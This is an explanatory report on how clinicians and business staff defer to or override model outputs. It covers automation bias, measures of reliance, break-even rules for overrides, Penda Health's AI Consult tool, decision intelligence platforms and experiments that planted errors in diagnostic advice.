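# Human judgement with model outputs in clinical and business decision support

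## What it means to defer to a model or to correct it

Many hospitals and companies now show employees the output of a computer model before they make a decision, but leave the decision to them. The output may be a risk score, a warning, a sales forecast, a recommended price or an answer from a chatbot. In medicine, such software is called clinical decision support, and it gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice while they are deciding. Software firms sell companies a broader product called a decision intelligence platform, which explicitly models a business decision and uses data and AI to support, augment or automate it.

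For about three decades, researchers have studied what people do with model outputs, and the results conflict. In many experiments people follow wrong advice, while several records of daily work show people setting aside good advice. The conflict comes partly from the settings, since many experiments use vignettes, which are written cases that stand in for a real patient or business decision. It also comes partly from loose use of words such as "reliance" and "override".

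When a hospital doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software compares the order with the patient's record and may warn of an interaction with another medicine. The doctor can cancel the order, change the dose, or dismiss the warning. Dismissing it may be correct, for example if the patient has stopped taking the other medicine and nobody updated the record, or it may be a mistake made by a tired doctor.

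Business decisions work in much the same way. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) describes a company that runs job applicants through an automated assessment. A hiring manager receives a recommendation to hire or not to hire, then makes the decision. The software has data that the manager never sees, but the manager has talked to the applicant and so has soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to code as data. The manager may also simply prefer people who are pleasant to work with. Better recommendations therefore improve the company's hiring only if they lead managers to make better decisions.

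In both examples, the person and the model produce the decision together, so its quality depends on more than the model's accuracy. Deference means adopting the model's output in place of one's own judgement. An override is any departure from a recommendation, whether the recommendation was right or wrong. A correction is an override in which the person rejects or changes an output that is wrong. A hospital log of 500 overrides may therefore contain anywhere from zero to 500 corrections.

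Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure this behaviour, distinguishes over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Complementarity means that a person and a model do better together than either does alone, but experiments have often failed to produce this result.

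### Where the two worries come from

Concern about too much deference to automation began in aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly scenarios in which the automated aids sometimes failed. They used the term automation bias for the errors that follow when people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it in nearly the same way, as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it.

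Automation bias produces commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In *Automation*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka measured both with 80 students and a simulated flight task. Some students had an automated monitoring aid that prompted them about events on their instruments. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate.

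Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students who watched the gauges without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Overall, however, they did better, with about 89% of their responses correct, compared with 84% for the students without the aid. Automation can therefore have a net benefit even when it causes automation bias, though people who quote only the error figures often leave this out.

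Skitka then wrote scenarios that presented a computer's recommendation alongside a conflicting gauge reading. The bias disappeared, and people tended to follow whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look at the other evidence. The problem would be much harder to fix if they looked at that evidence and disbelieved it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, also gives attention the central role, but it finds the bias in experts as well as novices and concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

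*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, recounts how the idea later moved into medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a test of the drug-warning software described above. When the software failed to display a warning it should have, participants missed 28.7 per cent more prescribing errors than they did without the software. They also made commission errors by acting on false warnings.

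The opposite worry, that people defer too little, comes from research on judgement and forecasting. Psychologists had known since the 1950s that simple statistical formulas often match or beat expert judgement, and that experts were slow to use them. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this reluctance algorithm aversion, which means preferring human judgement to a more accurate algorithm. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it than on a human forecaster, even when the algorithm was more accurate.

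Alert fatigue, a problem in hospitals, resembles algorithm aversion but has a different cause. People with alert fatigue pay less attention to warnings because too many of them are unhelpful. A doctor with alert fatigue may have no objection to algorithms in general but may have learnt from long experience that the one issuing the warnings often gives false alarms.

### Four cases, and why agreement proves little

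Suppose a doctor must decide whether a patient has pneumonia. The doctor forms a first judgement, sees the model's answer, and then decides. The first judgement and the model's answer can each be right or wrong, which makes four cases. The table shows how often each case occurs if the doctor alone is right 80 per cent of the time, the model is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. For example, both are right 72 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9).

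| First judgement | Advice | What the final decision reveals | Cases in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Nothing about reliance, because both answers are the same | 72 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeping the first judgement is a correction; switching is over-reliance | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | Switching is well-placed deference; keeping the first judgement is under-reliance | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Nothing about reliance, because both answers are the same | 2 |

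von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a scheme of this kind, which they take from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. They insist on the point about the cases of agreement: when the first judgement and the advice coincide, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or merely thought the same.

The doctor in the table never looks at the model's output, yet agrees with it in 74 cases out of 100. A 74 per cent agreement rate in a hospital's or firm's records therefore does not show that anyone used the model.

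The rate of agreement also does not show whether the decisions are good. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right 66.7 per cent of the time and people who follow it equally often. They are always right if they reject exactly the wrong answers, but right in only 33.3 per cent of cases if they override only right answers.

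McLaughlin and Spiess explain the difficulty in terms of what the manager would have done if the recommendation had been different. A manager who "complies" would follow the recommendation whether it was to hire or to reject, while one who "ignores" it would make the same decision either way. If the recommendation is to hire and the manager hires, both descriptions fit.

Researchers can record a person's first judgement before showing the model's advice. Von Felten and colleagues did this with 46 people who classified fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, saw a model's answer, and then classified the same patients again. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a similar set-up and calculates a "switch rate" only from cases where the first decision differed from the model's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes access to the person's own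 prior prediction, partly so that researchers can work out how well an ideal combination of that prediction and the model's would have done.

The method has drawbacks. In ordinary work hardly anyone writes down a first judgement, and writing it down may make a person more attached to it. The first judgement can also become less independent over time. Von Felten and colleagues noticed that repeated contact with a model could shift the answers people gave before they saw its next advice.

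The alternative is to vary the advice at random. Suppose a company takes a pool of similar applicants and randomly displays "hire" or "do not hire" for each one. Managers hire 70 per cent of the applicants marked "hire" and 45 per cent of those marked "do not hire". Because the two groups are otherwise alike, the advice must have decided the outcome in 25 per cent of cases, which is the share in which managers complied. They would have hired 45 per cent and rejected 30 per cent whatever the screen displayed. This calculation assumes, as McLaughlin and Spiess do, that no manager does the opposite of what the software recommends. It gives a share for the whole group but cannot identify which individual decisions the advice changed. Hospitals also would not show randomly chosen wrong advice about real patients, which is one reason so much of the evidence on wrong advice comes from vignettes.

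Once researchers have a baseline, they can separate a person's general willingness to take advice from the ability to tell good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten datasets and more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting fake videos. Person and AI disagreed in about a third of cases, and people mostly kept their own answers. They adopted the AI's answer 34 per cent of the time when it was right, and abandoned their own right answer 20 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong. People therefore moved more readily towards right advice than towards wrong advice, though the gap is modest.

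At those rates, the doctor in the table would keep 6.4 of the 8 right judgements that the model contradicts and accept about 6.1 of the model's 18 correct answers that would fix the doctor's mistakes. With the 72 cases in which both are right, that makes 84.5 right decisions in 100, better than the doctor alone and worse than the model alone.

### Measuring a partial move

A yes-or-no decision allows a person only to stay or to switch. With forecasts, prices and doses a person can go part of the way, and psychologists measure how far with the weight of advice:

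weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first)

A supply planner expects sales of 100 units. The model's forecast is 140, and the planner settles on 110. The planner has moved 10 units out of a possible 40, so the weight of advice is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the planner ignored the forecast, 0.5 means the planner moved halfway to it, and 1 means the planner adopted it.

Whether 0.25 is too little depends on how accurate the planner is relative to the model. If both forecasts are free of systematic bias and their errors are independent, the best weight for the advice equals the variance of the planner's errors divided by the sum of the two variances. If the two are equally accurate, the planner should therefore give the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0.25 would be right only if the model's errors had three times the variance of the planner's, so planners who give a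 more accurate model that little weight are neglecting useful information. A single outcome can't show whether the weight was right, because sales of 120 would suggest that the planner should have moved further, while sales of 90 would suggest that any move was a mistake.

The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, so it again can't be used when the person and the model already agree. When the two are close but not equal, the weight can be extreme. For example, a planner who starts at 100, sees 102 and ends at 105 gets a weight of 2.5. Averages can also mislead, because an average weight of 0.25 could come from four planners who each move a quarter of the way towards the advice, or from three who ignore it and one who copies it.

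### When overriding pays

For yes-or-no decisions there is a simple test of whether the person adds anything to the model. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *w* the share of its right answers that the person wrongly overrides, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. The accuracy of the team is then

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The left-hand term counts the right answers that survive the person's review, and the right-hand term counts the wrong answers that the person repairs. The person adds value only if the total exceeds *a*, which the model would have achieved alone. Subtracting *a* from both sides leaves (1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*, or

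*w* < *c*(1 − *a*) ÷ *a*

If a model is right 90 per cent of the time and a reviewer corrects half of its errors, the reviewer fixes 50 of the 100 wrong answers in 1,000 cases. But if the reviewer also wrongly overrides more than 50 of the 900 right answers, or about 5.6 per cent, the organisation would have made more right decisions by accepting every output unread. With a model that is right 98 per cent of the time, the same reviewer corrects 10 errors in 1,000 cases, so the limit on wrong overrides falls to 10 of the 980 right answers, or about 1 per cent. Even for a reviewer who corrected every error, the limit would be only about 2 per cent.

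In other words, the rule requires more than half of all overrides to be corrections. This is a demanding standard, and people can fall far short of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. A language model gave advice, and the researchers chose the listings so that it was right on exactly 75 per cent of them. Participants who saw only the model's overall verdict corrected a respectable 43.8 per cent of its wrong answers. By the formula, they would have matched the model's accuracy if they had overridden 14.6 per cent of its right answers, but they overrode 32.2 per cent. Their accuracy was 61.8 per cent, compared with the 75 per cent they would have achieved by always following the model.

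Other participants saw more detail about the advice, and the best group reached 66.9 per cent. Across the experiment, people overrode the advice in 30.5 per cent of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. However, Mishra and colleagues did not record participants' first judgements, so their figures cannot show how much of the agreement was deference or how well participants would have done without advice.

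The rule needs adjusting when some errors are worse than others. McLaughlin and Spiess allow the harm of turning away a good worker to differ from the harm of hiring a bad one, and the same logic applies to overrides. If each error the doctor corrects would have done five times as much harm as each error the doctor introduces, the limit for the 90 per cent model rises from 5.6 to about 28 per cent. Overrides that increase the number of errors may then still reduce the total harm. When there are more than two possible answers, *c* should count only the wrong answers that the person replaces with right ones, because someone who rightly rejects a diagnosis of dengue must still choose between influenza and a cold.

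### Why following wrong advice can be reasonable

Following a wrong output is not always a failure of judgement. The doctor in the table disagrees with the model in 26 cases out of 100, and the model is right in 18 of them. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, the doctor does best to defer every time, and makes 90 right decisions instead of 80. A researcher who then grades the decisions one by one will count the other eight disagreements as over-reliance, even though the doctor had no way to tell them from the 18 in which the model was right.

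*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways to judge whether a person relied on a model appropriately. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the advice turns out to be right, while strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person had good reason to expect the model to do better than they would. In one example, a person is right 60 per cent of the time and a model is right 99.999 per cent of the time. If unsure, the person should obviously follow the model, and it would be odd to call this inappropriate on the rare occasion when the model errs. In another, two loan applications have identical details and receive identical advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, the lender was right to follow the advice in one case and wrong in the other, although nothing distinguished the two applications when the lender had to decide.

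Strategy-graded reliance seems the better standard for judging people, though it is harder to apply because it depends on what the person could have known. A model's average accuracy is only a starting point. Fok and Weld mention photographers who generally trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it errs. A doctor might doubt an output because of an odd value in the record or something the patient has said. Under the break-even rule, such a sign justifies an override only if it appears among wrong outputs more than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*) times as often as among right ones. That is nine times for a model with 90 per cent accuracy and forty-nine times for one with 98 per cent. A vague feeling of unease will rarely meet that standard, and will meet it less often as the model's accuracy rises.

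The students in Skitka's study still had no excuse, because they knew the gauges on the same screen were accurate and could have caught each wrong instruction with a glance. Errors in medicine and business are seldom so easy to catch, and people would rather avoid the effort of checking. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

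Reluctance to check a model's output is sometimes laziness and sometimes a sensible use of time. If a model is right 98 per cent of the time and a reviewer catches half of its errors, the reviewer will find an average of one mistake per 100 checks. At two minutes a check, finding each mistake takes more than three hours. That is worthwhile if the mistake is a lethal combination of drugs, but probably absurd if it is a slightly high price on a used car.

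## Where clinical and business software places the model's output

How long it takes to check a model's output depends heavily on the software around it. A doctor can check a drug warning in seconds if the screen shows the patient's other medicines beside it, but may not bother if that list is three screens away. Software designers can affect people's judgement without changing the model, through six choices: what form the output takes, when it appears, whether it interrupts the user, what happens if the user does nothing, which cases the user sees, and what the software records and feeds back.

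### Six design choices

The simplest form of output is a score, such as a 12 per cent risk that a patient will develop sepsis. The doctor must still decide whether 12 per cent is high enough to act on. With an alert, somebody has already made that decision for the doctor by choosing the score at which it appears. A doctor who sees no alert may assume that the patient is safe, which is how omission errors arise. A ranked list of diagnoses shows several options, but it draws attention to those at the top, and doctors can easily forget a disease that is not on the list.

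When the software writes a draft, such as a treatment plan or a letter to a supplier, the person edits it instead of writing their own, and any mistake they overlook goes out under their name. With a chatbot, the person chooses the questions, so two doctors with the same patient may get different advice. A doctor who has overlooked something important may not know to ask about it.

Model output that appears before a person has formed a view can shape what they look for. If it appears afterwards, they can compare it with their own independent judgement, but they have to do the work of reaching that judgement first. The output can also come too late, since people find it awkward to reverse a decision they have already announced.

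People will probably see output that interrupts them, such as a pop-up, but they may not think about it. Each interruption also takes time from other work, and too many unhelpful ones cause alert fatigue.

The default is whatever happens if the person does nothing. A doctor accepts a recommended dose by doing nothing if the prescribing system fills it in, but has to enter it if the system only displays it beside an empty box. Designers can also make refusal harder by requiring a reason or a second signature. In the data-labelling experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, extra work discouraged people from correcting wrong suggestions, so requiring a reason for refusal probably prevents some corrections as well as some careless overrides.

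Routing determines which cases a person sees. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 insurance claims and gets 900 right. The company sends a reviewer only the 100 claims the model is least confident about, of which the model got 60 right. A reviewer who corrects half of the 40 errors can wrongly override up to 20 of the 60 right answers, or a third, before the review does more harm than good. If the same reviewer read all 1,000 claims and still corrected half the errors, the limit would be 50 of the 900 right answers, or 5.6 per cent. Under routing, however, the reviewer cannot catch the other 60 errors, because they are among the 900 claims that nobody reads.

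The last choice is what to record and who sees it. A useful log holds the person's first entry, the model's output, the final entry and, if possible, what happened next. The person can use it to learn when to trust the model, and a manager can use it to press the person to follow the model. Gartner's *Increase Human and Machine Intelligence Through Reciprocal Augmentation*, guidance from a research and advisory firm, recommends that supply-chain companies also use people's reactions to refine their models. This helps only if the reactions are mostly right, because a model trained on bad overrides will repeat their errors.

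### Triage, simultaneous aids and second readers

Radiologists have names for some common combinations of these choices. One is triage, in which software analyses each scan as it arrives and moves suspected emergencies, such as a bleed in the brain, to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads every scan, so a false alarm does little more than change the reading order. A missed bleed is more serious, because that patient may wait behind others whom the software has moved up. Radiologists might also read a scan less carefully because the software has not flagged it.

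A simultaneous aid displays marks or scores on the image while the radiologist reads it. This is quick and can draw attention to something the radiologist would have missed, but the radiologist never forms an unaided view. Software used as a second reader hides its marks until the radiologist has finished an unaided reading, then shows them for a second look. This takes longer, but it gives the radiologist a first judgement to compare with the output. If the software stores that judgement, researchers can tell whether the radiologist deferred to the output or already agreed with it. The first reading may still be less thorough than it would be without the software, because the radiologist knows the marks will follow.

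"Second reader" has another meaning in breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a further review settles their disagreements. Some hospitals have tried replacing one of the two with a model. The remaining radiologist may then never see the model's output, leaving whoever settles the disagreements to defer to it or correct it. Two studies of "AI as a second reader" may therefore be about different jobs.

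### AI Consult in Penda Health's clinics

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship but no medical degree. In February 2024, Penda added a language-model tool called AI Consult to its electronic patient record, and in January 2025 it introduced a redesigned version. Both versions used OpenAI's GPT-4 models in the same network of clinics, so comparing them reveals a good deal about the effect of placement.

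In the first version of Penda's software, the clinician had to press a button and choose one of four prompts. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) describes these as requests for a full review of the case, a summary of no more than one paragraph, a management plan and, from September 2024, comments on the clinician's notes. The software sent the model the visit's record without the patient's identity and displayed the reply. Penda had added the summary prompt because clinicians found the replies too long. It accounted for 61 per cent of uses, and the full review for 15 per cent.

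Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that clinicians used the tool's first version in only about 60 per cent of visits. Even that figure seems to fit only the tool's heaviest users. Obong'o and colleagues found that clinicians used it in 21.7 per cent of 258,106 visits between February and October 2024, though the share rose from 4 to 47 per cent over the period. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, report 46.8 per cent for July to September, with seven of the 16 clinics above 60 per cent by September.

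Interviews with staff suggest that clinicians did not use the tool more often because they tended to skip it when a case looked familiar. Familiarity is a poor guide to which cases they will get wrong, because a wrong diagnosis often looks familiar to the person making it. Obong’o and colleagues warn that overconfidence will lead clinicians to underuse any tool that they have to ask for help. When clinicians did ask, the reply led to no change in the notes in 62 per cent of the 1,469 consultations that Agweyu and colleagues reviewed.

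The redesigned version automatically sends the record so far to the model in the background when a clinician finishes typing in the chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications field and moves to another field. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then leave the record as it is or change it, and a change triggers another check.

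In one visit, a clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis in a 17-month-old child with diarrhoea and prescribed rehydration salts, zinc and metronidazole, an antibiotic that also treats some parasites. The child's stool test had found no parasites. The model returned red and recommended stopping the metronidazole, and the clinician removed it. The clinician could check this advice against the stool test in the same record, much as the students in Skitka's experiment could have checked their gauges.

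Penda found the right moment for the check by trial and error. It first called the model only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable about taking it back. If the check comes too early, the model reviews notes that the clinician has not finished. In one test version, acknowledging a red alert counted as leaving a field, which triggered a check of the unfinished notes. That check could produce another red alert, and acknowledging that alert triggered yet another check. Engineers fixed this by excluding acknowledgements from the trigger.

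The advice also had to arrive quickly. Penda chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models for this reason, but staff who watched clinicians at work found that replies still arrived late because so many clinicians were using the system at once. Engineers then cut the average wait to less than three seconds. Faster replies did not help clinicians who wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. The green tick also saves time, because without it clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

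To avoid alert fatigue, Penda had to decide which problems deserved a red alert. It defined each colour, with examples, in the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with each record. Missing vital signs triggered a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues thought these alerts were reasonable, but satisfying them would have required clinicians to change their note-taking drastically, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. In response to clinicians' feedback, Penda also changed the prompt so that the tool would not recommend tests that its clinics could not do.

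Fewer alerts can prevent more errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 visits contain a serious error. A sensitive threshold flags 45 of them, along with 300 visits that are fine, so only 13 per cent of alerts are useful. A more selective threshold flags 30 of the errors and 30 visits that are fine. If clinicians act on 90 per cent of the useful alerts under the selective threshold, they fix 27 errors. To fix more under the sensitive threshold, they would have to act on more than 60 per cent of the useful alerts, despite seeing almost seven false alarms for each one. False alarms still occurred at Penda, where one clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing an injection even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

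Penda also tracked how clinicians responded to the alerts, mainly through the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in any category was red. Half of the clinicians had no access to the tool, but Penda ran it silently on their visits so it could measure their rate too. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among those who could see the alerts. Penda then told each clinician in that group their own rate and how it ranked against their colleagues', and had peers coach them. Their rate fell to about 20 per cent, while it stayed at about 40 per cent among clinicians without the tool. Penda also made the tool more reliable during the study, so the feedback and coaching may not have caused the whole drop.

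The left-in-red rate counts all overrides, whether or not they were mistakes. Independent doctors found a meaningful diagnostic error in 46.2 per cent of visits where the last check of the diagnosis was red, and in 20.5 per cent where it was green. A red was therefore informative, but the doctors, who often disagreed with one another, found no such error in more than half of the visits left in red. A clinician trying to improve their ranking would have had reason to change the diagnosis in those visits too.

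A later randomised trial used the redesigned version without extra incentives to follow its advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, note that clinicians could copy parts of the advice straight into the record. This makes the advice easier to accept, and some of the improvement in clinicians' notes may therefore be the model's writing. Korom and colleagues, whose study OpenAI funded, found fewer clinical errors with the tool, but the randomised trial found no significant reduction in treatment failures.

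### Support, augmentation and automation

Companies buy decision intelligence platforms to make similar arrangements for business decisions. In January 2026 Gartner published its first comparison of vendors of these platforms, *Magic Quadrant for Decision Intelligence Platforms*. In it, Pidsley and Idoine (2026) require a platform to let a company set out a decision's inputs, steps and outputs, run the decision, monitor it and keep an audit log. Fintech News lists loan approvals, fraud detection, supply chains and pricing among the typical uses.

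Gartner's *Would You Let Artificial Intelligence Make Your Pay Decisions?* treats decision support, augmentation and automation as degrees of AI use. paretos (2022), a software vendor, defines them much as the rest of the industry does. Decision support gives people analysis and lets them decide what to do. Augmentation recommends a decision, and automation makes the decision and carries it out. A loan officer with decision support might see an applicant's payment history and the default rate among similar borrowers. With augmentation, the officer would see a recommendation to lend up to £8,000. With automation, the software would make the loan, and the officer might not learn of it until the next morning.

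Pidsley and Idoine use finer labels for individual products. In "approved decision augmentation", their label for CRIF's StrategyOne, the system needs a person's explicit approval. In "audited decision automation", their label for Aera Technology's Decision Cloud, the system acts and people review the decision later. FICO's platform offers "autonomous decision automation", in which people review decisions only when necessary. When the reviewer is busy, a loan that needs approval is delayed, but one that only needs an audit reaches the borrower before anyone has checked it. A later review may improve future decisions, but it can correct that one only if the company can undo it.

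Gartner (2021) advised companies to automate repeatable decisions that they understood well and whose risks were manageable, and to use decision support where people contribute value judgements or sanity checks. Kjell Carlsson, a Gartner analyst, discussed the new market with SD Times. According to the article, full automation suits small credit decisions and instant car-insurance quotes, while augmentation means managing sign-offs and ensuring that a person has taken in the relevant information. Managing sign-offs is much easier than ensuring that someone has taken in the information, because software can record that a manager opened a page and clicked "approve", but this is weak evidence that the manager thought about it.

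The promised benefits deserve some caution. Aera Technology's claim that companies now want to expand this kind of decision-making with "speed, governance, and measurable impact" is a sales pitch. Pidsley and Idoine predict that by 2030 people will trust explicitly modelled decisions five times more than ungoverned ones, and that such decisions will be 80 per cent faster. In the same report, they criticise two of the vendors, ACTICO and Decisions, for offering little evidence of business value.

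### A forecast and a price on the screen

Suppose a planner at a drinks company opens next month's forecasts and finds that the software has filled in 1,400 cases for one supermarket chain. That figure will go to the factory unless the planner changes it, so leaving it unreviewed has the same effect as accepting it. The planner knows that the chain is about to open a new branch and types 1,800. Before saving the change, the software requires a reason code from a menu with entries such as "new outlet", "promotion" and "data error". Choosing one takes a few seconds, which may discourage needless changes, and gives the company a crude record of the planner's soft information. If the menu also includes "other", hurried planners will probably choose it often.

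If the chain then buys 1,700 cases, the company can see that the model was wrong by 300 and the planner by 100. After several hundred overrides, it can work out which reasons tend to go with good ones. SD Times identifies managers' reluctance to let software track and judge their decisions as a challenge for the whole market. Comparing forecasts with sales is unreliable when the forecast limits what the company can sell. If the planner cuts the forecast to 1,000 and the factory makes only 1,000, the chain cannot buy more, so the cut looks perfect even if the chain would have bought 1,400.

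A price that needs approval has the opposite default. Health Data Management's *Why humans still hold the advantage in decision automation* describes a stage at which a buyer or pricing analyst reviews a clearance plan before it takes effect, and a final stage at which the system sets prices without review. Suppose a shop has 600 winter coats left at £80 and the software recommends £56. The analyst sees both prices and the number of coats the model expects to sell, with buttons to approve, edit or reject. The coats stay at £80 until the analyst presses one. If the price never changes, the sales records won't show whether the analyst thought £56 was too low or never opened the screen.

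Suppose the analyst has 400 recommendations to handle by noon. Approving them all takes one click, while each refusal takes an edit and perhaps a reason, so a high approval rate is poor evidence that the analyst agreed with the prices. Sales figures are also less informative than they were for the planner. If the coats sell out at £56, the company still doesn't know how many it would have sold at £65. To find out, it would have to charge different prices in similar shops.

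## Experiments that give clinicians right and wrong advice

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. For each vignette, they could choose to read a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, and they could use their normal reference sources. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered, and planted errors in three of the six recommendations for the other half. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify*, required the errors to be subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor.

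Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. Physicians given unaltered advice also put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the others.

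If these averages cover all six vignettes, they understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the advice in the error group was sound. If the physicians in that group did as well as the other group on the three vignettes with sound advice, they put the right diagnosis first in about 62 per cent of the cases with planted errors. On that assumption, the errors prevented nearly three in ten of the right diagnoses they would otherwise have made, but they still got most of these cases right. Some presumably caught the error, and others never saw it, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT. Because there were only three planted errors, the result also depends heavily on how convincing those errors were.

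Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result resembles the known effect of inaccurate information from any source. A mistaken referral letter or a senior colleague's confident guess can also mislead a doctor. An earlier experiment, *Do as AI say*, gives them some support. It presented physicians with eight cases and right or wrong advice, labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Wrong advice made the physicians less accurate under either label.

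The reply weakens the claim that doctors are especially vulnerable to AI, but in practice one model may still repeat the same mistake across a whole hospital. The hospital can show every doctor a chatbot's opinion on every patient, while a colleague gives an opinion on only a few difficult ones.

The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so the difference between its two groups combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. If physicians without AI would have put the right diagnosis first in 90 per cent of cases, right advice added almost nothing and the planted errors caused nearly all of the difference. If they would have done so in only 62 per cent, the planted errors did no harm and the whole difference came from the help the other group received. Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias, but that term describes only the harm.

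An earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did compare physicians with and without a language model. Its 60 physicians had also had AI training, but those who worked unaided cannot serve as the missing control group because the two trials tested different people at different times. Members of the group, including Sheikh and Alizai, have since tested a nudge to reduce automation bias with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1.

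Two years before the Qazi trial, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), an experiment that included a baseline without AI help. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part. They viewed nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The AI model read chest images, and the researchers deliberately made some of its predictions systematically biased.

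Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73 per cent of the time. Predictions from the standard model, shown with explanations, raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while biased predictions without explanations lowered it by 11.3 points. Accuracy was only slightly higher when the biased predictions came with explanations (63.9 per cent, compared with 61.7 per cent without), and the difference was not statistically significant, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

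When explanations were present, biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 9.1 points, roughly twice as much as standard predictions raised it. At those rates, clinicians would have done better without AI if more than about a third of the predictions had been biased.

### How often wrong advice overturns a right judgement

Researchers can look for overturned judgements more directly if they know each doctor's judgement before the advice appeared. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 pathology experts, 25 of them qualified pathologists and most with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again, this time with an AI model's estimate on the screen. The researchers used the real output of a working image-analysis model,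 which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the proportion of tumour cells needed for a type of DNA test. In 38 assessments, a participant who had been right without the model gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong estimate. The researchers divided these 38 by all 560 AI-assisted assessments (28 participants with 20 images each) and reported an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent.

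That denominator includes cases in which the model was right and cases in which the participant's first judgement was wrong. Wrong advice could not have overturned a right judgement in either, so the rate must be higher among the cases where it could. If 140 of the 560 assessments had paired a right first judgement with wrong advice, for example, participants would have given way to the advice in 27 per cent of them.

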